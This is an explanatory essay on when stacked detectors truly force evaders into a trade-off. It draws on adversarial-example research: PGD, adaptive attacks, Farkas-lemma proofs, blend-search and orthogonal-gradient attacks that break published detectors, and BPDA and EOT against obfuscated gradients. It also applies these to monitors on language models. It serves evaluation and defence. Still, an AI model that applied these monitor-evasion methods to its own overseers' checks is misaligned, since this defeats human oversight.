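# When evading one monitor trips another: real and apparent trade-offs in detection

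## What a forced trade-off would have to be

A detector is a test that flags some cases and lets the rest through, as a spam filter does with email. Designers who distrust a single detector often add another, and they tend to defend the pair by claiming that evaders face a trade-off, because whatever gets them past one detector will either trip the other or make evasion no longer worthwhile. Researchers have made such claims about image classifiers, messages hidden in ordinary text, and monitors on language models. Sometimes a theorem supports the claim, but often the only support is that the attacks somebody tried failed, which is much weaker evidence.

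Cash deposits in the United States are an everyday example. Banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000, as well as multiple transactions by one person that total more than that in a single day, according to *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Someone can avoid these reports by spreading a large sum over several days in smaller deposits, but a run of deposits just under the limit is itself a pattern that bank staff look for. Splitting a sum to avoid a report, which the law calls structuring, is a crime, and the bank may have to disclose it.

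The trade-off may be almost impossible to avoid for a person who carries banknotes to a counter in their own name. But FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US banking regulators, says that laundering schemes will likely involve structuring unless the cash leaves the country or is deposited with the money of an otherwise legitimate business. Those exceptions show that the trade-off only constrains the strategies its designers had in mind. The same guidance also tells banks not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring, since harmless customers do this too.

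A monitor is any test that accepts or flags an input, an output or a model's internal state. An evader is anyone or anything that tries to reach a goal without being flagged, such as an attacker, a sender of hidden messages or a model. A monitor's acceptance region is the set of cases it lets through. When there are several monitors, the evader has to stay within their joint acceptance region, which is the set of cases that all of them let through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. A claim about detection means little without this rate, because a monitor that flags everything is impossible to evade but useless.

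### Adversarial examples and the search for them

Much of the public evidence on evasion comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a non-random change too small to see could switch a network's answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to people.

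The perturbation budget, usually written ε, defines "slightly" by setting the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. A common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. With a budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.01.

Such small changes can do so much because their effects add up. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an attacker can raise or lower each pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight, so that every change moves the total in the same direction. The total moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and no other change within the budget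 moves it further. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If the weights average 0.1 in size, a budget of 0.05 shifts the total by 0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.92. In the paper's experiment, the error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under an attack with a budget of 0.25.

A neural network is not linear, but near a given image it often behaves roughly as if it were, and its gradient plays the part of the weights. Training uses a number called the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the error grow. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial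 Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss for the true label y, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down. Proj moves any pixel outside the budget back to the edge of the budget. The loss rises at each step, and the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. After some number of steps, the attacker checks whether the model gives a wrong answer and, if it doesn't, tries again from another random start.

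An attacker has to know the model to compute the gradient directly. A white-box attacker is assumed to know the model, its weights and the defence, which is deliberately generous. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) connects this assumption to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its opponents know everything except an easily replaced key.

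An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Suppose the defence is a classifier with a detector beside it. The attacker includes the detector's score in the search objective and, at each step, tries to raise the classifier's error and lower the detector's score together. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, warns that detectors can look effective against attacks on the classifier alone and then fail once the attacker includes their score.

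A defence may be weak even if it has been tested with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them with well-known tools. The designers of almost all these defences had run adaptive attacks of their own. Some had reused an attack built for a different defence. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search would have failed to find a working attack.

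Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this kind of work, but that conclusion has held up poorly. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, and built a benchmark to test whether language models could find such breaks unaided. In the version they presented in July 2025, their best ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Current agents would very likely do better.

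### Two sets that must not meet

A trade-off is forced only if every case that reaches the evader's goal trips at least one monitor. A single case that reaches the goal without tripping any monitor refutes the claim that the trade-off is forced, however many other attempts have failed.

Many claims are more modest and concern how much the evader must give up to pass the monitors. The evader might have to make a larger change to the input, hide a smaller message, or perform worse at a task. Such a trade-off is forced below a stated level if every case in both G and A requires giving up at least that much. For example, a bank might flag every cash deposit above $10,000 and every customer who makes more than two cash deposits in a week. No customer can then deposit more than $20,000 a week in cash without being flagged. A customer can still deposit $100,000 unflagged, but it takes at least five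 weeks.

Both sets need a definition before testing starts. If a designer claims that a classifier withstands changes of up to 1.5 under one distance measure, an attacker who makes a larger change, or uses another measure, may learn something useful but has not disproved the claim. In other settings, limiting the size of the change is the wrong restriction. The author of a malicious program does not care how much of its code changes, as long as the program still works and the malware filter accepts it. G is then far larger than the set of programs within a small distance of the original, and evidence about small changes is of little use in assessing it.

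Failed attacks cannot show that G and A are disjoint. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random sampling is very unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A directed search does much better, but if it finds nothing, that shows only that one method with one set of parameters failed.

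The early one-step attack is a good example. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial images, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work found many defences that stopped the one-step attack almost completely, in some cases only because the gradient near the image pointed in a useless direction. This is one form of obfuscated gradients, in which a defence makes gradient search fail even though successful attacks exist.

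*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test whether a failed attack is evidence that a defence is strong. Evaluators alter the defence so that it is vulnerable by construction, then run their original attack on the altered version. If the attack fails there too, its earlier failure was not evidence of strength. Passing this check makes an evaluation more believable, but does not prove that the defence is strong.

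A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that evades the monitors. If a change of 0.05 passes them, the smallest such change is at most 0.05, and a better attack may lower that figure. A theorem that no change smaller than 0.02 can succeed gives a lower bound, which no later attack can undercut. Certificates, which are proofs that no change within a given distance alters a model's answer on a given input, provide lower bounds of this kind.

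In the linear classifier above, the two bounds are equal. Its absolute weights sum to 78.4, so an image with a total of 1.96 needs a budget of 1.96 / 78.4 = 0.025 to reach the dividing line at zero. Pushing every pixel by that amount is enough to reach the line, and no smaller budget is.

The same asymmetry applies to reported robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They measured this accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran, so better attacks could only lower it.

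### A linear example

Suppose a case consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the evader reaches the goal if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. One monitor flags any case with x₁ above 0.4, and another flags any case with x₂ above 0.4. In a case that avoids both flags, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is too low to reach the goal. The trade-off is therefore forced, because every case that reaches the goal sets off at least one monitor. An experimenter who tried a million combinations would see the same pattern, but only the proof covers every combination.

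Now suppose there is a third quantity, x₃, that no monitor covers and that counts towards the goal at half weight, so the evader needs x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ to reach 1. Evasion is then possible, because (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) passes both monitors and gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. But an experimenter who always left x₃ at zero would have the same record of failures as before, and could not tell from the million failed attempts whether the trade-off is forced.

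A monitor that caps x₃ at 0.3 restores the trade-off, since the maximum is then 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.95. Any cap below 0.4 would work. A much lower cap would leave a wider margin but flag more harmless cases in which x₃ happens to be high.

The example also works if x₃ has no cap but each unit of it adds one unit to the evader's cost. The case (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) reaches the goal, so the evasion cost is at most 0.8, but this bound is loose. Because x₁ and x₂ together contribute at most 0.8 to the goal, 0.5x₃ must contribute at least 0.2, so x₃ is at least 0.4. The case (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) attains this minimum, so the evasion cost is exactly 0.4.

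So far each monitor has measured a separate quantity. The claim that evading one monitor trips another usually means that a single change moves a case away from one monitor's limit and toward another's. Suppose the goal is x₁ ≥ 1. A contrast monitor flags a case when x₁ − x₃ exceeds 0.3, and a level monitor flags it when x₃ exceeds 0.2. Raising x₃ lowers x₁ − x₃ but moves x₃ toward its own limit by the same amount. Adding the two limits gives x₁ ≤ 0.5 for any case that evades both monitors, so the goal can't be reached without tripping at least one of them.

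This is a minimal example of a conservation argument, an argument that detectability can move from one monitor to another but cannot disappear. It holds here because only x₃ can offset x₁ in the contrast monitor. If that monitor instead responds to x₁ − x₃ − x₄, and nothing limits x₄, the evader can pass both monitors by setting x₁ to 1, x₃ to 0 and x₄ to 0.7.

### Farkas' lemma

Each of these impossibility proofs works by multiplying the monitors' limits by suitable weights and adding them up to get a ceiling on the goal. The weights were 1 and 1 for the two caps of 0.4, and 1, 1 and 0.5 once x₃ also had a cap. When the limits and the goal are linear, Farkas' lemma guarantees that if the goal can't be reached within the limits, some set of weights will prove it.

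Let monitor i accept a case x whenever aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where aᵢ lists the coefficients it applies to the numbers in x and bᵢ is its limit. Let the goal be c·x ≥ g. Provided that the monitors together let at least something through, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some case x satisfies every monitor and also reaches the goal.
- There are weights λᵢ, none of them negative, such that the weighted sum of the aᵢ equals c and the weighted sum of the bᵢ is less than g.

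Both cannot hold, because if the weights exist, any case that satisfies every monitor has a value of c·x no greater than the weighted sum of the limits, which is less than g. The weights must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, which would turn an upper limit into a lower one.

The harder half of the lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever evasion is impossible. A designer who correctly claims a forced trade-off in a linear setting can therefore always support the claim with a short list of numbers that anyone can check by addition. The lemma also shows where the example with the free x₃ fails. The goal has a coefficient of 0.5 on x₃, but every monitor has a coefficient of zero on it, so no weighted sum of the monitors can match the goal.

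Real monitors are rarely linear, but the lemma also applies to a common kind of neural network. Its units, rectified linear units, pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once we fix which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a set of linear constraints. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of a network, can split the problem into such cases and refute them one at a time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting proof as a tree of cases with a Farkas combination at the end of each branch. A successful attack is easier to check, since anyone can run the input through the network and look at the output.

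This is difficult because the number of cases can double with every unit. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a verifier to make the two bounds meet on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Of 90 searches for the smallest per-pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, 38 finished. In those 38, a strong gradient attack needed an average change of 0.042, and the proved minimum averaged 0.038.

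On average the attack came close to the true minimum, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result, because gradient search had settled in a local minimum. Random steps before the search did not help much. Mądry and colleagues had conceded that their own restarts could not rule out isolated, stronger attacks. The same verifier also supported their defence, which trains the network on adversarial examples. It showed that the defence had raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2, on 35 comparable searches. Failed attacks could not have given this support, because the verifier's result covers every possible attack on those images.

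For larger networks, verifiers usually replace the exact problem with a simpler one that also allows behavior the network cannot produce. The lower bound stays valid but becomes loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such bounds with the results of projected gradient descent on ten MNIST images. For both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, the proved minimum was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change the attack found. The smallest change that would evade the network lay between those two values.

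## Two image tests that were said to exclude each other

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, proposed a detector made of two tests and argued that an attacker who passes one will fail the other. They started from two facts about ordinary photographs. Random noise rarely changes the label a good classifier gives them, yet a search along the gradient nearly always finds a tiny change that does. Both hold because the wrong labels lie close by in only a few directions, which random noise is very unlikely to hit. Yu and colleagues took the second fact, which earlier designers had treated as a weakness to repair, as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image.

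Their noise test adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's output probabilities change a lot. Their step test runs a gradient attack on the image and flags it if changing the label takes many steps, since a natural image should be easy to attack. One version steers toward a chosen wrong label, and another accepts any new label. The detector flags an image that fails the noise test or either version of the step test.

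### Why the tests seemed to conflict

The decision boundary is the surface where a classifier switches from one label to another. An ordinary attack stops soon after crossing it, which leaves the image close to the boundary. The image passes the step test, but noise easily pushes it back across, so the noise test flags it. An attacker who knows about the noise test can move the image deeper into the region of the wrong label, where noise is unlikely to change the label. But the image is then many steps from the boundary, so the step test flags it instead.

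Yu and colleagues saw this pattern in 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When their attack ignored the noise test, that test alone separated attack images from natural ones perfectly. When the attack also tried to make its images resist noise, their noise scores fell into the natural range after about 100 steps. The step counts began to rise above the natural range at almost the same point, and by 400 steps the bulk of the two groups of images hardly overlapped.

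They then built an adaptive attack on the whole detector, which minimised a sum of four losses:

L* = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ falls as the classifier moves toward the wrong label, and L₂ falls as the image becomes more resistant to noise. L₃ and L₄ are proxies for the two versions of the step test and fall as a single step comes closer to changing the label. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, so that nearly every attack fooled the classifier. The other three terms had no weights of their own.

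The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, which often left visible distortion. With thresholds that flagged 20% of natural images, the detector caught 49% of attack images in the worst of six attack settings on ImageNet. With thresholds that flagged 10% of natural images, it caught 26%. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector, caught almost nothing under a comparable attack.

Which test caught more images also depended on the attack's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. At a low rate, the noise test caught 59% of the images and the step test for a chosen label caught 21%. At ten times that rate, the figures were 7% and 72%. After 50 steps, the loss term L₁ had levelled off and L₂ was back at its low starting value, but L₃ had stayed high. Yu and colleagues attributed this to an inherent conflict between L₃ and the other terms. They concluded that attackers face a "fundamental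 trade-off" and called the tests "mutually exclusive", though they did not say that their detector was unbeatable.

These results do not show that the two tests strictly exclude each other. If nearly all the attack images fooled the classifier and the detector caught 49% of them, then about half fooled the classifier and passed every test. The back-and-forth between the tests could come from a real conflict or from a crude search that overshoots in one direction or the other. The loss curves are also ambiguous, because L₃ measures how close one step comes to changing the label, whereas the step test allows more than one step. An image with a high L₃ may therefore still pass.

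### Natural images pass both tests

Yu and colleagues knew that natural images pass both tests, and called this "almost paradoxical". At a false-positive rate of 20%, four in five natural images pass, so there were always some images that both tests would accept.

This alone does not make an attack succeed, because an attack image must also be misclassified and lie within the perturbation budget of the original photograph, and a natural picture of something else does not meet those requirements. But it does undermine the argument that the two tests conflict. If resisting noise forced an image away from the decision boundary, natural images could not both resist noise and lie near the boundary. The designers needed a reason why natural images can combine the two properties and altered ones cannot. They postulated that even an attacker with full knowledge would find the combination hard to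 imitate, and offered experiments but no proof.

The linear digit classifier described earlier shows how an image can have both properties. If each of its 784 weights is 0.1 in size, the image that is 0.025 per pixel from the boundary has a total of 1.96. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, the amount Yu and colleagues used on ImageNet, is four times as large as the attack, but its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. The resulting change in the total has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28, so the boundary is seven standard deviations away.

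Suppose the noise test requires a distance of at least three standard deviations, or 0.84. Suppose the step test measures distance perfectly and flags any image that needs a change of more than 0.03 per pixel to reach the boundary, which is the limit Yu and colleagues put on the search inside their own step test. The largest total it allows is then 0.03 × 78.4 = 2.35. An image passes both tests if its total is between 0.84 and 2.35, or between −0.84 and −2.35. One of these bands is on the correct side of the boundary, and the other, equally wide, is on the wrong side.

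The attacker can therefore move the image from 1.96 to −1.96 by changing each pixel by 0.05, and both tests will give the same scores. Every image that passes this step test is within 0.03 of the boundary, so a change of at most 0.06 takes it to its mirror image. If we ignore that brightness must stay between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 is always enough, so evading one test doesn't force the attacker to fail the other.

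The tests do make evasion harder in this example, though this is a much weaker result than mutual exclusion. Reaching the boundary takes a change of 0.025 per pixel, while passing the noise test on the far side takes (1.96 + 0.84) / 78.4 = 0.036. Real networks lack this example's symmetry, so the calculation does not establish anything about the networks that Yu and colleagues used. It does suggest looking for a successful attack in a band a little way past the boundary.

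### The search along a line

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector in their 2020 study. They doubted that any search could reduce all four losses at once, since combining even two often takes careful tuning. They suspected that L₁ would dominate the result because L₂, L₃ and L₄ had no separate weights.

The published success rates also suggested a problem with the attack. Attackers commonly use one of two standard losses to make a classifier err, and the choice usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most. Here the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% of the time with the other. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that its version of projected gradient descent left out the usual sign operation.

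Without the sign, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident and as large as 1 when the top two labels are nearly tied. The gradient of the other standard loss varies much less, which explains the gap between the success rates.

Tramèr and colleagues did not try to repair the four-part loss. They first ran 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, with the sign, to get an image x′ that the classifier confidently mislabelled. This image was too deep in the wrong region to pass the step test. They then looked at blends of the original image x and the attack image:

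x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

At α = 0 the blend is the original image, and at α = 1 it is the attack image x′. Every blend stays within the budget, because no pixel changes more than it does in x′. Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes failed, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search worked better. If a blend resists noise but is too far from the boundary, the search moves toward the original. If it is close to the boundary but noise changes its label, the search moves toward x′. If it fails both tests, the attacker generates a new x′ and starts again.

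In the linear example, an attack with the full budget of 0.1 moves the total from 1.96 to −5.88, which is much too far below zero. The halfway blend has a total of −1.96, so the search succeeds on its first try.

The real attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attack images. Tramèr and colleagues got these results under the original paper's assumptions about what the attacker could do. The band of acceptable wrong answers therefore existed around nearly every image they tested, and the earlier 49% detection rate reflected the weakness of one search.

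This leaves open how much the tests hinder an attacker with a smaller budget. When Yu and colleagues cut the budget from 0.1 to 0.03, their worst-case detection rate rose from 49% to 57%. But they used the same flawed attack, so the increase is weak evidence of the tests' true effect.

### Would the usual gradient steps have helped?

The detector also lacked the sign operation. Yu and colleagues had told Tramèr and colleagues that this was intentional. The step test is meant to measure how far an image is from the boundary, but without the sign its count depends heavily on the classifier's confidence, so two images at the same distance can need very different numbers of steps. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better with standard steps, but left the question to readers as an exercise.

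An earlier defence relied on noise alone, and other researchers broke it by making attack images that the model classified with more confidence. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that the detector's step test would have stopped that attack.

Later work is similar to the exercise but doesn't answer it. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) also attacked each incoming image and counted the steps, and one of their methods used the sign. But they flagged images that were too easy to attack, the reverse of the step test. On CIFAR-10, the sign method needed an average of 14 classifier queries for attack images and 65 for natural ones. This is expected, because ordinary attack images sit just past the boundary. To deal with attackers who push images further past it, they added a separate detector for large changes and a classifier trained on adversarial images.

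*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes another detector that uses signed steps, and reports that the attack on Yu and colleagues' detector made this one only slightly less effective. That is weak evidence that the second detector is robust, because an attack designed for one defence often fails against another for reasons unrelated to the other defence's strength.

Whether signed steps would have saved the original detector still appears to be an open question. They would have made the distance measurement more accurate, but accuracy may not be enough. In the linear example, the step test measures distance perfectly and still accepts the mirror image. Adding Zhao and colleagues' lower limit on the step count would not change this, because the mirror image is exactly as hard to attack as the original.

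### When an attack works against itself

Other detectors have seemed to impose a trade-off because of how attackers searched for adversarial examples. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attributed this to "perturbation waste", which occurs when a search satisfies one constraint by more than it needs to while still violating another. For example, it might lower the detector's score far below the threshold on an image that the classifier still labels correctly.

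Adding the losses together can cause this, because the sum can keep falling while only one of its terms improves. A suitable weight could prevent the waste, but the attacker does not know it in advance, and a weight that works at the start of a search may be wrong by the end. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports a related fault in attacks on classifiers without detectors, where a dominant term in the loss could produce a weak attack and the other term did better alone.

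Bryniarski and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, selective gradient descent, alters the image until the classifier gives the wrong label, then targets the detector for as long as the wrong label holds, so no step goes toward a goal already reached. But if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the one before.

Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Let a be the direction that helps most with the goal the attacker is working on, and b the direction that helps most with the other. The attacker moves along

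d = a − ((a·b) / (b·b)) b

This direction is at right angles to b, so a small step along it leaves the other goal roughly where it was.

For example, a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8) conflict, since a·b = −0.6. The formula gives d = (0.64, 0.48), which makes progress of 0.64 on the first goal and none on the second. Adding a and b gives (0.4, 0.8), which makes progress of 0.4 on both. But an attacker who gives b a weight of 3 moves along (−0.8, 2.4), which makes progress of 2.4 on the second goal and loses 0.8 on the first. Someone who saw only the weighted search might conclude that the goals exclude each other.

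Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four published detectors, each set to flag 5% of harmless images. An attack counted as a success if the classifier gave a wrong label chosen in advance and the detector did not flag the image. The table shows the result from the better of the two methods for each detector.

| Detector | What it looks for | Success rate reported by its designers | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 |
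|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Signs of weak spots planted during training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity inside the network | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second network that processes a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Unusual relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

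Even with thresholds so strict that the detectors flagged half of all harmless images, attacks with the larger budget succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time. The evidence on steganalysis is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a simpler final classifier.

Neither selective nor orthogonal steps were always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis with the smaller budget, selective steps succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal steps only 37%. Anyone who tried only orthogonal steps would have thought the detector much stronger than it was. For this kind of reason, Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying their attack blindly to new defences. They did not test the attack on Yu and colleagues' detector.

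### Opposed gradients

Designers have continued to cite conflicting gradients as protection. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that compares an image with 50 altered copies of itself. One test checks whether the copies get the same label as the image, and another checks whether a second network represents them similarly. He, Yang and colleagues argued that an attacker needs a large change to pass the label test and a small one to pass the similarity test, so the two gradients cancel out.

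They measured only a modest conflict between the gradients. With one step size, the conflict rate fell from 56% to 49% as the attacker's budget for changing the image grew, and two unrelated gradients would disagree on the direction for about half of all pixels by chance. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the system's robust accuracy under orthogonal gradient descent was 88% with a budget of 0.01 but only 14% with a budget of 0.031. They also reported that an attacker can satisfy both tests once the change is large enough. Their results are therefore evidence that using both tests makes evasion harder, at least for the attacks they tried, but not that passing one test rules out passing the other.

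In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found much stronger opposition with a more recent detector. It tries to reconstruct a network's earlier activations from its last layer and flags images for which the reconstruction is poor. It combines this with a test of output stability. On 1,000 successful attack images, the researchers measured the cosine between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for passing the reconstruction test. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The median was −0.76, and 99.8% of the values were negative.

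Yun and colleagues describe this as a strong local trade-off. A cosine of −0.76 corresponds to an angle of about 140 degrees between the gradients. A small step at right angles to one gradient still makes about 65% as much progress on the other goal as an unrestricted step of the same length. Only exactly opposed gradients would rule out such a step. Even then, the measurement would apply only to one point, and the attacker could take another route.

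The attack results support this. At a budget of 0.031 and a false-positive rate of 5%, orthogonal gradient descent fooled the classifier and passed the combined detector on 66% of images. An attack using an ordinary weighted sum of losses did so on 77% to 79%.

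## Defences that only hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a designer can make them fail by making the gradient useless, without making the classifier any stronger. Evasion then looks harder than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design has this effect. They described three ways this happens and worked out how an attacker can get around each.

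### How a defence breaks the search

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or points the wrong way, often because part of the defence jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Tiny changes in brightness almost never alter the row, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

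The linear digit classifier from earlier shows why hiding the gradient may protect nothing. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel down to the nearest tenth before classification. The gradient is then zero, so a gradient search cannot take a step. But an attacker can ignore the rounding and shift each pixel by 0.05 according to the sign of its weight. If brightness values are evenly spread, about half the pixels cross a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by 0.1. The total moves by about 784 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3.92, the same as without the rounding.

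Athalye and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which traces how each part contributed to it. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the part whose output jumps with a smooth function. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually points in a helpful direction, though the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth function on both passes made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective.

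Thermometer encoding had reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, with a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced this to 0%. A version trained on adversarial images had reached 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network weaker. The training images came from the designers' own weak attack and did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

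Randomness can also hide the gradient. One defence resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at random within a blank frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a gradient computed for one can be misleading for the next. The designers tested the defence with an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. The attack's images fooled the classifier under those combinations but often not under others, because the attack had overfitted. The designers dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible".

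An attacker does not have to try every combination, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation of the image x, f is the classifier's output, and E is the average over all transformations. At each step, the attacker draws a few new transformations, averages their gradients and moves in that direction. This method, Expectation over Transformation, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues tested each attack ten times and counted it only if the classifier was wrong all ten times. Against another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough.

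Some defences are both discontinuous and random. One of them rebuilt each image from patches of clean images, and its designers had measured accuracy above 60%. An attack that combined the remedies for these two problems reduced accuracy to 0%.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long chain of computations, because the backward pass multiplies the effects of all the links. If each of 100 links scales the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it remains. If each scales it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend contains such a chain. Before classifying an image, it uses a model of ordinary images to change the input into a similar but more probable one. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks through the whole chain, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to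 approximate the gradient without going back through the chain, and accuracy fell to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues also proposed a remedy for long chains, which is to search over a different variable. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. An attacker can therefore limit the search to images the generator can produce, which the defence should leave unchanged. They found adversarial examples of this kind for handwritten digits, and a perfect version of the defence would have had 0% accuracy against them. But the real defence finds the closest image only approximately, so it altered the attack images and the attack failed. They went back to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

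### Seven of nine

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. They found that seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They described six of these as completely broken, although two kept 5% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. All the attacks stayed within the limits that the defences' designers had set.

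The two exceptions were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a related method called cascade adversarial training. Neither adds anything that would hide the network's gradient. Gradient attacks work normally on these networks, succeeding on some images and failing on others, and Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what the designers had claimed. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for hidden gradients described below. But a defence with a useful gradient can still be weak. At a budget of 0.015, the cascade method kept about 15% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70%.

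The problem has persisted. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work showing that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can also hide gradients under some training settings. It also covers defences that clean images with diffusion models, a more recent version of the idea behind PixelDefend. The robustness of these defences collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random draws.

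### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect that the attack was weak, rather than conclude that the defence works. They were writing about image classifiers, but each result suggests a way to check the claim that evading one monitor trips another.

One sign that a defence only hides the gradient is that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack. Many steps should do at least as well as one, so the longer search has probably settled in a local optimum, where no small step helps even though better points exist elsewhere. An evaluator can run the same check on a pair of monitors by trying a crude evasion alongside the elaborate one. If the crude evasion gets past both monitors more often, the elaborate one's failures are poor evidence of a trade-off.

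It is also suspicious if a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, beats a white-box attack, because a white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information. With thermometer encoding, adversarial images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. For monitors, the corresponding check is to compare an evader who knows everything about them with one who only learns which cases they flag. If the less-informed evader does better, the better-informed one's search is faulty.

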